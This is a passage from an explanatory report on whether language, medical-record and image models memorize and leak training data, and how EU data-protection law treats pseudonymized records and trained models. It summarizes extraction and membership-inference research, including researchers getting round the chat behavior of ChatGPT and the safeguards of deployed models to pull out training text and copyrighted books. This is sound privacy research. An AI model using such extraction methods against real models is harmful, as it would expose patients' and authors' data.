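A large language model can reproduce text from individual training documents even when it performs about as well on new text as on its training text, because average performance can conceal a few memorized examples. For years, many researchers assumed that large models would not leak individual documents, since this similar performance suggested that they had memorized little. Carlini and colleagues tested the assumption on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated a large number of samples, used several measures to select 1,800 that might be memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted strings appeared in only one training document, although a document can repeat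 a string many times.

Nasr and colleagues then found that earlier tests had underestimated how much training text models release. They prompted models whose training data is public with short fragments of Wikipedia text, and searched that data for every run of 50 or more tokens in the output. Between about 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the output was training text, and larger models released more. ChatGPT at first seemed to release almost none, because OpenAI had trained it to respond as a chat assistant. But this training had not removed the memorized text, and after the researchers found a way around the chat behavior, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for 200 dollars.

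Newer commercial models have the same weakness. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four deployed models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the book nearly verbatim and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent, both without any attempt to bypass safeguards. After the researchers bypassed the safeguards of the other two, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10 percent or less. These percentages are weak evidence of how much models reveal about patients, because a famous novel exists online in many copies and quotations, while a discharge summary may appear in the training data only once. They are better evidence about safeguards, which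 did not prevent copying in two of the four models and only delayed it in a third.

Most users do not try to extract training data, and the man in the invented case asked only for a sample note. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech measured how often three models reproduce long runs of training text under ordinary use. When the prompts were everyday sentences, fewer than 1 percent of outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens from the training data. The share was 1.4 to 2.8 percent when the prompts were similar in subject to the training data, and 9 to 13.6 percent when they were the opening of a real training document. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9 to 41.4 percent. Most of that text was licenses, computer code and standard notices, but some runs had appeared only once in the training data.

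These models had not yet gone through chat training, which may raise or lower the rates. The gap between everyday and related sentences still matters for hospitals. Nearly all the prompts a note generator receives resemble its training data, so tests with general questions would probably understate what its users see.

### Recall or a good guess?

A model can infer a correct answer that its training data did not contain. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between inference and memorization. A model should suggest the disease for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's training record mentioned tuberculosis.

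It can be harder to tell whether a real output comes from a memorized record or a general pattern. When the researchers tested a model trained on hospital codes, it predicted HIV for a patient whose blood test showed a very low count of one type of immune cell. Doctors would suspect HIV too, so the prediction doesn't point to memorization. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and almost no other details, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its generated histories. The team flagged this case for further testing because the prompt gave no clear sign of the condition. But heavy drinkers fall more often, so this prediction may also reflect a general pattern.

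The cleanest test in such a case would be to train the model twice, with and without the patient's record, and compare the results. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes this idea as counterfactual memorization, the change in a model's loss on an example when the example is left out of training. If the model trained without the record predicts the diagnosis just as well, it has inferred the diagnosis from other patients. The patient may suffer the same harm when a colleague reads the prediction, but the custodian's decision to share the record did not cause that harm.

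A model can complete a long passage verbatim without having trained on that exact passage, so even verbatim output needs checking. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token training passages whose second half a model could complete exactly. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them. Many of these still appeared in the data as near-duplicates or shorter overlaps, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. When the team also deleted passages that partly overlapped, the share fell to about 1 percent. The 40 percent figure is more worrying for a patient, because deleting one summary would leave the history that a doctor had pasted into the next.

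Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text is not necessarily evidence of memorization, because suitable prompts can make a model output almost any string. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that researchers can address this by comparing the results with those for similar text the model cannot have memorized. They tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from later articles. It completed the last 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of the training passages and 1.8 percent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. For 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74 percent and at most 0.04 percent. A long match is therefore good evidence of memorization if comparable new text almost never produces one, but a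 short match proves little by itself.

The hospital group and the company could run the same comparison with summaries written after the group copied the file, as long as those summaries repeated nothing from earlier stays. They would have to cooperate because the group has the summaries and the company has the model.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorized from what anyone could extract from it. Using a later novel by the same author as the comparison, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent would appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Some of the remaining passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to produce, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The distinction matters for liability because a patient whose record is encoded in a model may face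 no practical risk that a user will read it. However, better extraction methods could increase that risk, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

### Placing a leak on two axes

Tonekaboni and colleagues, in the 2026 paper that contains the note-generator example, propose two questions for judging a leak. The first is how much patient-specific information somebody needs to trigger or verify it, from none to facts linkable to a particular person. The second is what the model reveals, from linkable details to information that directly identifies someone. The copied brain scan needs no patient-specific information and reveals something linkable. The doctor who accepts an automatic completion supplies a few details of one patient's care and receives another patient's name and follow-up appointment details. The test on the tissue slide starts from one person's sample and reveals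 that she was in the cancer cohort, which is a linkable fact.

The paper groups its note generator with the brain scan. The invented case also belongs in that group if the question is how the text got out, but recognizing the colleague in it took linkable facts, so it is clearer to put the case in two groups. Testing with ordinary prompts before release could have shown the company that the model gave out real notes, even if the company knew nothing about the woman.

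Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend broader testing and stronger access controls for leaks that need no patient-specific information than for those that need facts available only inside a clinic. This makes sense for a public web page, but it can make a hospital's internal system look safer than it is. Hospital staff work with patients' charts open, so the model receives the kind of detailed prompts that made attribute inference most accurate in the *Hubble* tests. Requiring a login for the note generator reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but each of them can supply far more information about a patient than the man at the web page had.

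## How much do models trained on de-identified patient records leak?

Researchers attacking medical models have found anything from almost no leakage to wholesale copying. A model trained on the coded records of 228,508 patients showed little memorization of individuals, whereas image generators trained on 242 to 10,000 scans produced more copies of those scans than new images, on average. A language model trained on clinical notes revealed a great deal about a patient to someone who knew the details of her last appointment, but little if they knew only public facts about her. Some of the most alarming experiments used notes that still contained names, so their figures do not apply directly to a de-identified file like the invented hospital group's.

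### Coded hospital records

Hospitals keep much of a patient's electronic health record (EHR) as codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. A model can learn to predict the next code in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) ran six tests on one such model, EHRMamba2. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a public research collection of de-identified hospital records, so the team could check the model's output against the training records.

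In one test, the researchers deleted any codes directly related to a sensitive condition from part of a patient's record, then prompted the model with what remained. They generated many continuations and flagged the patient if more than 30 percent contained the condition. The table gives the number of patients flagged and the AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is the same as guessing.

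| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548, none flagged | 0.622, none flagged | 0.604, none flagged |
| First 10 codes | 0.672, 6 flagged | 0.706, 49 flagged | 0.669, 8 flagged |
| First 20 codes | 0.697, 8 flagged | 0.719, 41 flagged | 0.681, 11 flagged |
| First 50 codes | 0.742, 23 flagged | 0.751, 162 flagged | 0.724, 202 flagged |

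Given only a patient's age, the model did not reveal anyone's condition. Given 50 codes, 41 percent of its flags for infectious disease were correct, as were 58 percent for substance abuse and 72 percent for mental illness, but it missed about nine in ten of the patients who had these conditions. The improvement does not prove that the model remembered anyone, because more information can also improve guesses about patients outside the training data, and the researchers gave no matching figures for those patients.

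To distinguish memorization from inference, the researchers changed only the patient's age in the prompt. Medical patterns usually shift gradually with age, so a model that infers hepatitis C from general patterns in a patient of 52 should give it almost the same probability at 50 or 54. A model that has memorized one patient may make the prediction only at that patient's exact age. The researchers first tried the method on a toy model that they had built to memorize a pattern. It produced a rare code every time the prompt matched that pattern, but only about 2.5 percent of the time after they changed the first digit.

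EHRMamba2, by contrast, correctly predicted hepatitis C for one patient and alcohol abuse for another, and both predictions held up when the patients' ages were changed slightly. The alcohol prediction weakened at much older ages, which is consistent with the model using a general pattern. This is reasonable evidence that the model inferred the two diagnoses rather than memorizing them, but the test can miss memorization. Fifty codes can describe a patient so precisely that a model might reproduce her memorized diagnosis even when given the wrong age.

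The remaining tests found little evidence of leakage. Membership inference found no significant difference between 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data, even with 1,024 codes from each patient. A classifier used to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representations of patients did little better than guessing. The records the model reproduced most closely consisted mainly of routine laboratory tests with normal results. The team also prompted the model with diagnoses and procedures that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these prompts, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, led to sensitive predictions, but the prompts themselves already contained most of the sensitive information.

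In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and compared its predictions for them with its predictions for patients left out of training. In one test, they gave the model up to 400 tokens of a record and had it predict the next 100. Its accuracy rose with longer prompts for both groups and was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for the training patients.

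In a second test, the researchers chose 300 training patients and 300 other patients, all diagnosed with depression, and prompted the model with the shortest opening of each record that matched no other patient in the training data. The model mentioned depression in 16.4 percent of its continuations for the training patients and 16.8 percent for the others. Among patients without the diagnosis, the rates were 11.0 percent for training patients and 12.0 percent for others. The model had learned something about who becomes depressed, but it revealed no more about the patients it had trained on than about other patients.

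For the third test, the team trained a second copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every record. Because the labels were random, the model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. For patients in the training data, the AUROC for recovering the labels was 0.512 early in training and 0.549 when the model predicted new records best. It stayed at chance (0.5) for patients the model had not seen. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients reached 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorization.

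The model retained a little information about its patients as a group (AUROC 0.549), but too little to expose any individual. Among 228,508 patients, it gave more than 75 percent probability to the correct label for one and to the wrong label for another.

### Clinical notes

The first attempt to extract patient information from a language model trained on patients' notes also recovered almost nothing. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lehman and colleagues tried in 2021 to recover names and medical conditions from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT had been trained on notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the same hospital collection. Simple probes extracted nothing meaningful, but Lehman and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might succeed.

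Later models, which write long passages and have far more parameters, leak more. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters that was made by further training the general model Llama 2 on medical literature and MIMIC notes. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a MIMIC-III note, Me-LLaMA wrote a continuation that included at least 30 consecutive tokens of the real note, or about two lines, in 15.32 percent of cases. A smaller version of Llama 2 without the medical training did so in 0.10 percent. This result comes closest to the invented company's situation, because the notes had been de-identified and anyone can obtain the model's parameters.

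In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 10,000 records, one per patient, to suggest diagnoses for patients admitted through the emergency department at Yale New Haven Health. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6 to 54.8 percent, but it also increased copying. Given 50 tokens of a training record, the model reproduced a run of 30 or more tokens in 2.29 percent of cases, up from none before fine-tuning. With 500 tokens, the share rose from 7.24 to 28.17 percent. Because the model had not seen the records before fine-tuning, the 7.24 percent reflects ordinary predictability.

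The fine-tuned model also output 3,192 identifiers that appeared in the patients' records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues had left identifiers in the records to measure the risk, so this number overstates what a model trained on properly de-identified records would leak. Some of the names may belong to doctors, because the team counted clinicians too, and a model can get some ages right by guessing or by repeating the prompt.

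The researchers' manual review is more relevant to de-identified records. They read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals and found 98 sensitive details that standard definitions of an identifier do not cover, such as a history of substance use, a father's death or an unusual treatment. Software that removes identifiers would leave these in place. The review also found 30 identifiers that the detection software missed, although 23 were only the patient's sex.

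Stopping training early limits copying but does not prevent it. In a version of the Yale experiment that started from a medical model, copying had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the model was still improving. Its diagnoses were most accurate after the seventh pass, when it reproduced 30-token runs from 7.53 percent of the training records. After three more passes, accuracy had declined and the share of records had risen to 11.61 percent.

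Li and colleagues prompted the model with real notes, which few outsiders have. Ronaghi and colleagues tested what a particular kind of person could learn using information that person would plausibly have. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from small family practices in the United States. To see how bad the leakage could get, they kept the names in and chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 similar patients whose notes they had left out.

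Someone who knew a patient's age, sex, marital status, job and number of children could only guess at the sensitive diagnoses. But when the prompt gave the patient's name, date of birth, most recent visit date, doctor and practice, 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained verbatim training text, and the model disclosed abortions with an AUROC of 0.91 and HIV with an AUROC of 0.82. A billing clerk has the details in that prompt, and so does anyone at home who sees an appointment reminder.

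These are the highest disclosure figures for any of the medical language models discussed here, but about 36 percent of the matching text was template wording that doctors use for many patients, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have. The prompt also worked because the names and dates in it appeared in the training notes. De-identification removes those details, and it is uncertain whether a rare illness, an age and a month of admission could work instead.

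Membership tests on clinical language models have produced weaker signals. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a work in progress, found only a small difference between training records and other records for Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients.

### Scans

Hospitals have hoped to share artificial scans instead of real ones, because an artificial scan should not show a real patient. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial scans copy real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to real images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The researchers trained such models on four image collections and had each model generate as many images as it had trained on. The table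 gives ranges for the three-dimensional scans because the researchers used two model designs for them.

| Collection | Training scans | Share of training scans that the model copied | Share of generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT, areas around plaques | 242 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
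| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

On average, the seven models reproduced 37.2 percent of their training scans, and 68.7 percent of the scans they generated were copies. These models take no prompt, so a user could obtain the copies without knowing anything about a patient.

The figures depend on what counts as a copy. Dar and colleagues trained software to measure how alike two scans are, and compared each training scan with its closest match among scans of the same kind that the model had not trained on. They set a similarity threshold that 95 percent of those pairs fell below, and counted a generated scan as a copy if its similarity to a training scan was above the threshold. This method will sometimes mistake a similar scan for a copy. To find out how often, the team also looked for copies of scans the models had never seen, and wrongly found them for 2.2 percent of the brain scans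 and 5.9 percent of the X-rays. The rates for training scans were many times higher.

Most copies were also imperfect. Two experts reviewed 50 of the X-ray copies, and each rejected 6. One judged 6 exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other judged 13 exact. The rest differed in small structures, such as missing blood vessels. A copied X-ray carries no name, but Dar and colleagues cite earlier work that matched two X-rays of one patient taken at different times, even after the patient's condition had changed. Someone who has one of a patient's scans might be able to use it to find another in a supposedly artificial collection.

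### Why the results differ so much

The full-size model in the study by Stibbe and colleagues was too small to store its training data. It had 49.5 million parameters, which could hold about 178 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The training records ran to 290 million tokens, which leaves about 0.6 bits per token, but picking one token out of the model's vocabulary of 4,509 takes about 12 bits when no pattern helps. The 1,000 patients in the overfitted version had about 1.3 million tokens between them, so a model of the same size would have about 140 bits per token, enough to store every record several times over.

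The language models were more than a hundred times larger. Size also matters among models of the same design. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of the medical model Meditron reproduced clinical guidelines in 10.48 percent of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 21.78 percent. In the scan experiments, the smallest models generally copied less than the larger ones, except on the tiny heart collection.

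Training on more patients can reduce the share of images a model copies without reducing the number it copies. Dar and colleagues doubled the number of X-rays from 10,000 to 20,000 and trained the model on each one as many times as before. The share it copied fell from about a third to 17.7 percent, but the number rose slightly, from about 3,300 to 3,500. When they instead kept the total amount of training fixed, so that the model trained on each X-ray fewer times, the share fell to 5.7 percent. Randomly flipping and rotating the images during training had a similar effect, reducing the share for 10,000 X-rays from 32.6 to 5.6 percent, but it somewhat reduced image quality.

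Pasted histories may have added to the leakage in the family-practice experiment, where a note generated from appointment details drew on an average of 2.81 different notes about the same patient. Repetition can also inflate a leakage score without harming anyone. Li and colleagues read 400 long matches from the clinical guidelines and found that 192 were identical disclaimers.

The studies used models of very different sizes and counted different things (copied scans, two-line matches and recovered labels), so they don't establish that coded records are safe and scans are dangerous. The experiments on notes are the better guide for the invented company's discharge summaries, though its file has no names for a prompt to match.

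### What a failed attack can prove

A failed attack shows only that one method, with one prompt, did not work on one model. The 2021 probes of BERT failed, but five years later researchers using a newer model and a more realistic prompt extracted verbatim text almost every time.

Stibbe and colleagues acknowledge limits to their negative result on depression. Their prompts were short, and depression can appear in a record well after the point where the model's continuation ended. For about a third of the patients, the first depression code came after the thousandth token. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest leak, such as an excess of 1.6 percentage points for training patients. The random-label result is stronger because the overfitted model showed that the test works.

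An audit's sample size limits how much leakage it can rule out. If an auditor tries to extract 300 randomly chosen patients and recovers none, up to 1 percent of patients could still be recoverable, at 95 percent confidence. In a file of 200,000 patients, that is 2,000 people.

Some patients can also be at greater risk than an average suggests. In a *Nature* study, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) ran membership inference attacks on diagnostic models trained on seven kinds of medical data, including 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. These attacks infer whether a record was in the training data by comparing the model's confidence about the record with that of another model that has never seen it. Earlier studies had found such attacks no better than chance on average. This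 study calculated the risk for each patient separately and found that the attack failed for many but identified some as being in the training data with nearly 100 percent certainty. Patients from groups with few members in the data were at greater risk, and larger models put more patients at high risk.

An attacker needs the patient's record and access to both the model and computers running models trained on similar data, according to the Technical University of Munich's announcement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same patients are also easier to expose in other ways.

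When responsibility is being assigned, a reassuring average does not show that a particular patient was safe, and a patient cannot cite the near-certain membership results as evidence that the model would reproduce her record.

### Has anyone been identified through a released medical model?

No confirmed case is known in which an outsider identified a real patient through a released medical model. Tonekaboni and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the prevalence and severity of such leakage are poorly quantified, and their scenarios, including the note generator, are hypothetical. So is the Munich researchers' example of an insurer that raises a former cancer patient's premium after learning that her data trained a tumor model. Names did leak in the Yale experiment, but to researchers who already had the records.

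The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Patients rarely know which models trained on their records. Someone who recognizes a colleague in a generated note has little reason to report it, and a model that people run on their own computers leaves no log for anyone else to inspect. There may also have been few cases so far, because most of the successful attacks need part of the patient's record or details of her care, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that ordinary data breaches are often an easier way to get the same information.

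Memorization might also harm a patient without anyone identifying her. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records changes a model's predictions on her later records, even when her health has changed. In some cases, the model seems to rely on features of the person rather than of the disease. A woman who contributed scans while she was ill might later get a wrong diagnosis because the model associates her with the old illness. The paper describes this as a possibility and does not report any patient harmed this way. Removing her name from the records would not prevent the error, because the model would be responding to her body, which looks much the same in the next scan.

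## When does EU law treat pseudonymized records, or a model trained on them, as personal data?

The GDPR applies whenever someone handles personal data, so it can cover a file or a model even if no patient was harmed. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A regulator therefore has to establish that the information relates to a person and that someone could identify that person. Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the regulator must consider all the means of identification that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, taking into account factors such as cost, time and the state of the technology.

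Lawyers have long disagreed about whose means of identifying a person count. On the absolute reading, data are personal for everyone if at least one party can identify the person, so a coded file would be personal data in every recipient's hands for as long as the hospital kept the list of codes. On the relative reading, the answer depends on the holder, so a recipient who cannot get the list and has no other way to identify the patients holds anonymous data.

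The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final word on EU law, addressed this question in the 2016 Breyer case. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that federal government websites stored their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were temporary, and only a visitor's internet provider knew whose they were. The Court held that an address was personal data for the website operator if the operator had a legal way to obtain the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. A method did not count if the law prohibited it, or if it took so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification was insignificant.

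Both sides could cite this ruling. The Court asked what the website operator could find out, which fits the relative reading, but it also counted information that only the provider held.

### The coded comments in EDPS v SRB

The Court returned to the dispute on September 4, 2025, in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P). Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, had failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments before deciding whether to compensate them. According to *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025), participants registered with proof of identity and then answered seven questions on an online form. In all, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, and each comment received a random 33-digit code.

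The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, the advisory firm that had valued the bank. Deloitte saw the comments and the codes, but only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several participants complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, reasoning that the comments were still personal data when Deloitte received them because the information needed to identify their authors existed.

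The SRB challenged this decision before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and won in 2023. The General Court held that the EDPS should have examined whether the content, purpose or effect of the comments linked them to their authors, and whether Deloitte itself had any means of identifying the authors.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), its summary of the ruling, explains that a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and is therefore necessarily linked to the author, so the EDPS did not need to analyze the purpose or effects of the comments as well. By the same logic, a doctor's assessment in a discharge summary would seem to relate to the doctor as well as the patient.

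The Court rejected the EDPS's main argument about the recipient's position, holding that pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent anyone but the controller from identifying the people concerned. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court gives "personal data" the same meaning there as in the GDPR.

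The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty is part of the relationship between the controller and the person who supplies the data, so the Court judged it from the SRB's perspective at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the participants, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands. The Court sent the remaining issue, good administration, back to the General Court.

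A hospital that plans to send coded records to a company must therefore tell its patients about the company when it collects their data. It also needs a legal ground for the transfer. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) argues that a purely theoretical risk of identification on the recipient's side should count in favor of allowing the transfer. Because the records contain health data, the transfer must also fall under a specific exception in Article 9 of the GDPR, which otherwise prohibits their use.

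### Which recipients does the ruling free?

Chiara derives four conditions from the judgment. The controller's safeguards must prevent anyone from linking the data to a person, the recipient must be unable to undo those safeguards, and the recipient must have no other way to identify people. The recipient must also not pass the data to anyone reasonably likely to be able to identify them.

Deloitte was well placed to meet these conditions. It received filtered and categorized comments about a bank valuation, on a secure server that only a few of its employees could open. The company in the invented case holds 200,000 discharge summaries full of dates, illnesses and family details, and many of the patients are unique in the file. It cannot undo the coding, but it may be able to identify patients without doing so. If an AI agent can identify people from such text for a few dollars each, as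 Lermen and colleagues found for Hacker News users, the company will struggle to show that it has no other way to identify anyone. The relative reading therefore protects recipients of clinical text less than recipients of short survey answers.

The condition on passing data along is the hardest to apply. Under SRB and an earlier ruling on vehicle identification numbers, data can become personal when a recipient shares them with someone who can identify the person, even if the recipient does not know that identification is possible. Chiara finds it paradoxical that a company holding non-personal data may need safeguards to show that it tried to prevent identification by others. He cites legal scholar Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon's proposal to require both sender and recipient to protect such data against attackers and to ban the recipient from attempting re-identification.

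Chiara also raises the possibility that a contractor who receives coded data and cannot identify anyone might claim to hold no personal data and reuse the file to train algorithms. The Court did not rule on this, because the EDPS had argued too late that Deloitte was a contractor. The EDPB's draft guidelines would close this loophole, since they assess a contractor's data from the hospital's position.

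### Objections to the relative reading

The relative reading weakens patients' rights. If the company holds no personal data, a patient cannot use the GDPR to make it give her a copy of her record or delete it. She can turn only to the hospital, which may no longer control the company's copy. The case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* points out that pseudonymization used to be a security measure for data that the law covered, but may now take a recipient outside the law altogether.

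European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, doubts that recipients of pseudonymized data know as little as the theory assumes. Its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) argues that people often remain identifiable in such data because organizations combine, expand and share data sets. This fits the evidence on linkage better than the assumption of an isolated recipient with one file.

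Chatzitheodorou (2026) notes in *It's all 'relative'* that withholding a data set from a person's relatives does not stop others from identifying that person through the relatives' genetic information.

The newsletter digidata (2026) defends the Court in *Context Is Not a Loophole*. It predicts that if the law makes anonymization unattractive, organizations will keep processing identifiable data under heavier and more opaque compliance arrangements. But organizations also have an incentive to call their data anonymous, because doing so lets them escape most duties.

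Much depends on whether anyone checks recipients' claims that they cannot identify people, and Chiara expects auditing those claims to be the main task for regulators and courts. Some regulators already act when data is wrongly labeled as anonymized. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA 7 million euros over data it had wrongly treated as anonymized.

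The EDPB has changed its position. It supported the EDPS in the SRB case, but its draft guidelines of July 2026 accept the relative reading. *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen, 2026) notes that the guidelines would replace a 2014 opinion that European regulators had relied on for twelve years. The consultation has closed, but the EDPB has not yet published a final version. A second digidata article, *Anonymisation After SRB*, welcomes the change but considers the resulting framework too burdensome to be a serious simplification of the rules.

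### The proposal to rewrite the definition

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative reading into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the new wording for Article 4, information would not be personal for an organization that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would also not become personal for that organization merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. This last point goes beyond SRB and would remove the condition on passing data along. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymized data stop being personal for certain organizations.

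The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposal in a joint opinion. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They expected the negative wording to increase legal uncertainty. They also opposed the Commission's new power because it would let the Commission decide how far data protection law reaches. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the proposal would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports.

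In their first compromise in February 2026, the member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition and the Commission's power. They replaced both with a recital repeating the Court's statement that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone. EDRi saw the deletion as preserving a core safeguard but worried that the recital would encourage too broad a relative reading. Barczentewicz (2026) objects in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the compromise gives more interpretive power to the same regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

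According to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), a later compromise, dated September 3, would have stated that pseudonymized data are not personal for an organization that cannot identify the individual. A Council of the EU working paper describes a new Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text of the law and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymization and anonymization. The opinion would set criteria for deciding when pseudonymization prevents others from identifying people.

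The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026), it keeps the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR and adds wording on pseudonymization and on when someone is identifiable. It also includes a new exception, with safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, which could matter more to hospitals than the definition does. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) writes that the definition is unchanged only on the surface, since the pseudonymization rules are meant to make AI training easier.

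None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the member states only after that. Until they reach a deal, the existing definition applies as the Court interpreted it in SRB.

### Can a model contain personal data?

A model stores parameters rather than records, so regulators first had to decide whether the definition of personal data could apply to it. Ireland's regulator referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in September 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. Information can relate to a person even when nobody can read its encoded form directly.

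A model designed to provide information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. Any other model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Both assessments must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use.

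For a model to count as anonymous under the EDPB's standard, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be insignificant for every data subject. Knolle and colleagues showed that membership inference can fail for many patients and still succeed with near certainty for a few. Reporting only the average result would therefore not meet the standard. Neither would a small audit that recovered no records, since it could miss a few exposed patients.

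The EDPB allows less testing for a model that only employees can query than for a public one, which an unknown number of people can query using unknown methods. Regulators may also consider how the developer chose and prepared the data, whether it trained the model in a way that limits memorization, and how large the model is relative to its data. If a regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

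If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects any other organization deploying it to have checked how the developer obtained the data, and more thoroughly where the risks are higher. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB says that the GDPR does not apply to its operation and that the earlier violation does not make later use unlawful. A hospital buying a model therefore has good reason to ask for proof of anonymity.

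### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite position, arguing in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), that language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and retains only mathematical relationships between them, and in the authority's view these do not refer to a particular person the way an IP address can.

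If the Hamburg data protection authority is right, merely storing a model is not processing personal data. A patient could not require a developer to correct or delete her information in the parameters, although she could still assert her rights over a service's inputs and outputs. The developer would need a lawful basis for training on personal data, but a hospital could lawfully use the model even if the developer had none.

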